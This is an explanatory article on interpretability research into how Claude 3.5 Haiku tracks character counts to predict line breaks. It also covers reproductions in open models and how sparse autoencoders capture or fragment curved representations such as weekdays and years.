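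Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. The head's output converts this count into characters, at about four per token, and adjusts the estimate if the tokens are unusually short or long.

For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens, while supporting counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, it supports a count of about 40. It shifts this support towards 10 to 35 if the tokens it attends to are short, and towards counts above 40 if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different points in the line.

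In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Similarly, if one head contributes cos *t* along one direction and another contributes sin *t* along a perpendicular one, each output lies on a straight line, but their sum traces a circle as *t* increases. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single head couldn't produce this curvature alone, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and is limited by the curvature they already have. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

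### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline token, Haiku represents the width of the line that has just ended. This second quantity has its own family of sparse features and its own curve. The model has to compare the two curves to detect that a line is nearly full, and it does so with attention heads called boundary heads.

An attention head decides where to attend by taking dot products. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, and attends most to the tokens with the largest dot products. Suppose that a count of *i* lies at an angle of *αi* on a circle and a width of *k* lies at *αk*. Their dot product is cos(*α*(*k* − *i*)), which is largest when the line is already full. If the head's matrices also rotate the count by *αε*, the dot product becomes

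cos(*α*(*k* − *i* − *ε*))

which is largest when exactly *ε* characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

Haiku's heads behave much like this. Before the head's matrices transform them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, a count best matches a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

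A single matrix can slide a rippled curve along itself if the curve is made of waves. The matrix rotates all the waves at once, turning a wave with *n* cycles by *n* times the basic angle. An arbitrary winding curve has no such matrix. Haiku's curve is close to being made of waves, since waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine the distance from the edge, because its response both rises and falls as that distance increases. The first head the researchers examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different rotations. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their combined output forms a curve in two dimensions, with the possible distances evenly spaced along it. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance.

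About 90% of the way through the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions gave an AUC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% probability of ranking a randomly chosen place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers altered the remaining space in the "aluminum" prompt, the probability of a newline changed as the account predicts.

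Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### What each description makes visible

The researchers call the relation between their two accounts a duality. The same activation can be described by which features are active and how strongly, or by its position on a curve. The table describes the whole mechanism both ways.

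| Step | Sparse features | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | Ten features, each active over a range of counts | A curve in six dimensions |
| Comparison with the line width | An interaction strength for every pair of count and width features, in every boundary head | One rotation for each boundary head |
| Remaining space | A family of features, each active at certain distances from the edge | A curve in two dimensions |
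| Decision | Features that are active when the next word is too long, and others when it just fits | A flat boundary |

The two descriptions of the count alone are similar in length, since one uses ten directions and the other six. They differ more when the model compares the count with the line width. If there were ten features for each quantity, a feature-based description would need 100 interaction strengths for every boundary head, and a reader could easily miss that they all follow from one rotation. The features may describe the computation correctly but in a needlessly complicated way, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax.

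The geometry also led to a successful prediction. The first boundary head the researchers found had a nearly straight output, which couldn't produce the curve for the remaining space by itself. They reasoned that there had to be other boundary heads, and then found them.

Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attended instead to the characters "@@" in git diffs, a format for listing changes to code. This suggested that "@@" could disrupt the newline prediction elsewhere, so the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads' attention shifted away from the previous newline, and the model failed to predict the next one. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, but a few seriously disrupted the prediction, and most of those also looked like code. Pairs that drew more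 attention from the heads tended to reduce the newline's probability more. The researchers could predict this mistake by examining individual components, but not from the shape of the curve, which gave no reason to test "@@".

The sparse features were also less arbitrary than one might expect. Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, whereas on a uniform circle an SAE could place its entries anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the ranges develop. The larger dictionaries did not divide the curve more finely, but there was some splitting of another kind. Three features covered roughly the same range of counts, but one was active at all line widths, one mainly in long lines and one mainly near the edge.

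### Attempts to reproduce the curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers can't check these results directly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents broken into lines of 150 characters. In the table, accuracy is the share of line breaks that a model predicted correctly, and *R*² measures how well a linear probe at the best layer predicts the character count.

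| Model | Newline accuracy | Probe *R*² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (model family) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (model family) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

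In most of the models, the average activations formed a smooth curve in order of position, so the curve isn't unique to Haiku. But the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, whereas in Haiku it could already be read very accurately there. Three components were also usually enough, compared with six for Haiku. Some of these differences may come from the tests rather than the models, since T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

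The single line width makes another result hard to interpret. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, T-Tech estimated that the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 positions, close to the line width. But the positions only ran from 0 to 149, so the length of the turn could equally reflect the range tested. Repeating the test with other widths would separate the two explanations.

The table also shows that a readable count doesn't guarantee good line-breaking. The two Pythia models have almost the same *R*², but the larger one predicts line breaks far more accurately. Gemma-3-4B comes from a family that predicts most line breaks correctly, although its count is much harder to read. T-Tech didn't intervene to test whether the models use the curves.

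Todd and colleagues fitted a helix to the character count at layer 5 and removed its directions, with less clear results than those for Haiku. The removal had little effect on line-breaking within the original range of widths, but errors grew as the lines became wider. The model may have a second copy of the count, or the helix may leave out part of what the model uses.

They also trained a model to move its activations towards an ideal helix, as they had done with circles for the months of the year. Its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced straight line and 4.6 after ordinary training on line-breaking. So a helix was a better target than a line, but unlike in the month experiment, training on the geometry worked much less well than training on the task. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026),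 a partial reproduction with Llama 3.1 8B, also reports a disagreement with the original study.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about shape

Haiku's ten features divided the curve neatly, but other dictionaries might not. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE can find only concepts with certain shapes. Each dictionary entry is active in a region of activation space, and the SAE's design limits the shapes that region can take. An entry stands for one concept only if its region contains that concept's activations and excludes those of other concepts.

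In a standard SAE, which uses ReLU, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so the region where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a common variant, has the same limitation. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* entries with the highest scores. Whether an entry is active therefore depends on the other entries' scores, and the regions are wedges that can separate concepts by angle. But *k* is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

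For example, the seven weekdays lie on a circle, at the corners of a heptagon. If every day appeared at full strength, a standard SAE could have an entry for Monday alone, because a flat boundary can separate any one corner from the rest. But a Monday at half strength lies at 0.5 on the line from the centre to Monday's corner, and the line joining Tuesday and Sunday crosses it at 0.62. The weak Monday is therefore inside the shape formed by the other days, so any flat boundary that includes it also includes at least one of them. A TopK SAE could still recognise it by its angle.

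Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data. They created clusters of points in two dimensions and placed some so that no flat boundary could isolate them. They scored entries by F1, which is 1 when an entry is active for every point in a cluster and for no others. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that could be isolated and at most 0.5 on one that couldn't. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in the cluster.

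They also designed an SAE without these two limitations, called SpaDE. Each entry has a location in activation space, and its activity depends on how close it is to the input relative to the other entries. The number of active entries can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. It also had the most specific entries for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten kinds of object in an image model.

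SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide concepts too finely. All the tests used concepts that exclude each other, such as nouns and verbs, while a real activation usually combines many concepts. The results are strong evidence that an SAE's design affects what it finds, but they don't show which design suits language models best.

### One curve, many features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines what happens to a whole curve or surface when an SAE encodes it. The paper assumes that an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold relevant to the input, and distinguishes three outcomes.

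In capture, a small, fixed group of entries spans the space that contains the manifold, as when two entries can rebuild a circle. In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch of the manifold, and moving along it switches one entry off and the next one on. In dilution, many redundant entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

To measure how well an SAE captures a manifold, the researchers choose the entries that explain the most variance in it, one at a time, and rebuild the manifold from those entries alone. If the SAE has captured a circle, two entries should be enough to rebuild it almost perfectly. On artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, capture was best when the SAE could use an intermediate number of entries at once. It shared entries between unrelated shapes when it could use too few, and produced redundant entries when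 it could use too many.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, colour, age, days and years. The reconstructions kept improving as entries were added well beyond the number that capture would need, so on average the SAEs diluted the manifolds. For the concept of years, most of the SAEs learned some entries for the final digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. A researcher who looked at one of the final-digit entries would see "years ending in 7" and no sign of a continuous curve.

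The type of SAE also affected how it divided the space around the weekdays. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle and standard SAEs used straight boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts. Individual features matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when compared only on the activity that a particular manifold produced, so the shape was more stable than the list of features that described it.

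If SAE features are pieces of a curve, that could explain three complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may learn different features because they cut the same curve in different places. Steering with one feature may work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic labels may be misleading because a single piece has no clear meaning. T-Tech's study gives some support for the last explanation, since the automatic descriptions of its position features were often plausible but missed the features' role in counting. The other two explanations are reasonable but need direct tests, because SAEs could be unstable for reasons unrelated to curves.

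Haiku's ten features suggest that capture is not always the ideal outcome. The curve lies in six dimensions, so capture would require fewer features. Each of the ten covers only part of the curve, but together they reconstruct it well. They are also easier to interpret than captured coordinates would be. A feature that is active from 35 to 55 characters has an obvious meaning, whereas two features that are both active at every point on a circle mean little on their own. A dictionary can therefore be useful without being as compact as possible, provided that each feature covers a well-defined part of the curve and someone can identify the other features that describe it.

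### Putting the pieces back together

The search that found the weekday circle in GPT-2 grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that this can fail, because two entries that together capture a circle may be perpendicular, and entries on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The researchers instead group entries by how their activities depend on each other.

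They record only whether each entry is active, writing *sᵢ* = 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*)

The number *hᵢ* accounts for how often entry *i* is active overall. *Jᵢⱼ* measures the direct link between entries *i* and *j* after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two entries tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Links should be mostly positive for captured shapes and mostly negative for shattered ones, where an entry for Monday, for example, is rarely active alongside one for Thursday. A strong link of either sign suggests that two entries belong to the same shape. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative links, which makes the groups harder to find.

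The researchers compared five ways of measuring the links between entries for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of direction separated them less clearly. The comparison used only three entries for each concept, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank across a whole dictionary.

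They then ran the Ising method on an SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one the researchers hadn't anticipated, which seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because many SAE entries respond to a mixture of things, which limits how good the groups can be. They haven't reported whether steering along the new shape changes what the model writes about uncertainty.

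### The case for keeping sparse features

A researcher has to choose character count as the quantity to study before fitting a curve to it. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line-breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They didn't know to treat the line width and the current count as separate quantities, or that the model represents the width only at newline tokens. They also began by training probes for a single straight direction. They learned from the sparse features which quantities to study and where to find them.

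The features were also hard to interpret on their own: dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues measured their activity on text with known line widths. Such measurements require a variable that someone can name and control, which is easy for character counts but much harder for most of what a language model represents. The researchers had no curve for the part of the mechanism that identifies element 13 as aluminum, and relied entirely on features there.

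Features also revealed quantities that nobody was looking for. One family is active after a line that ended early and represents how much space was left. This helps predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. If a line stopped nine characters short, the next line probably begins with a word of at least nine characters. Gurnee and colleagues note that anyone who glanced at examples of these features would probably have dismissed them as responses to newlines.
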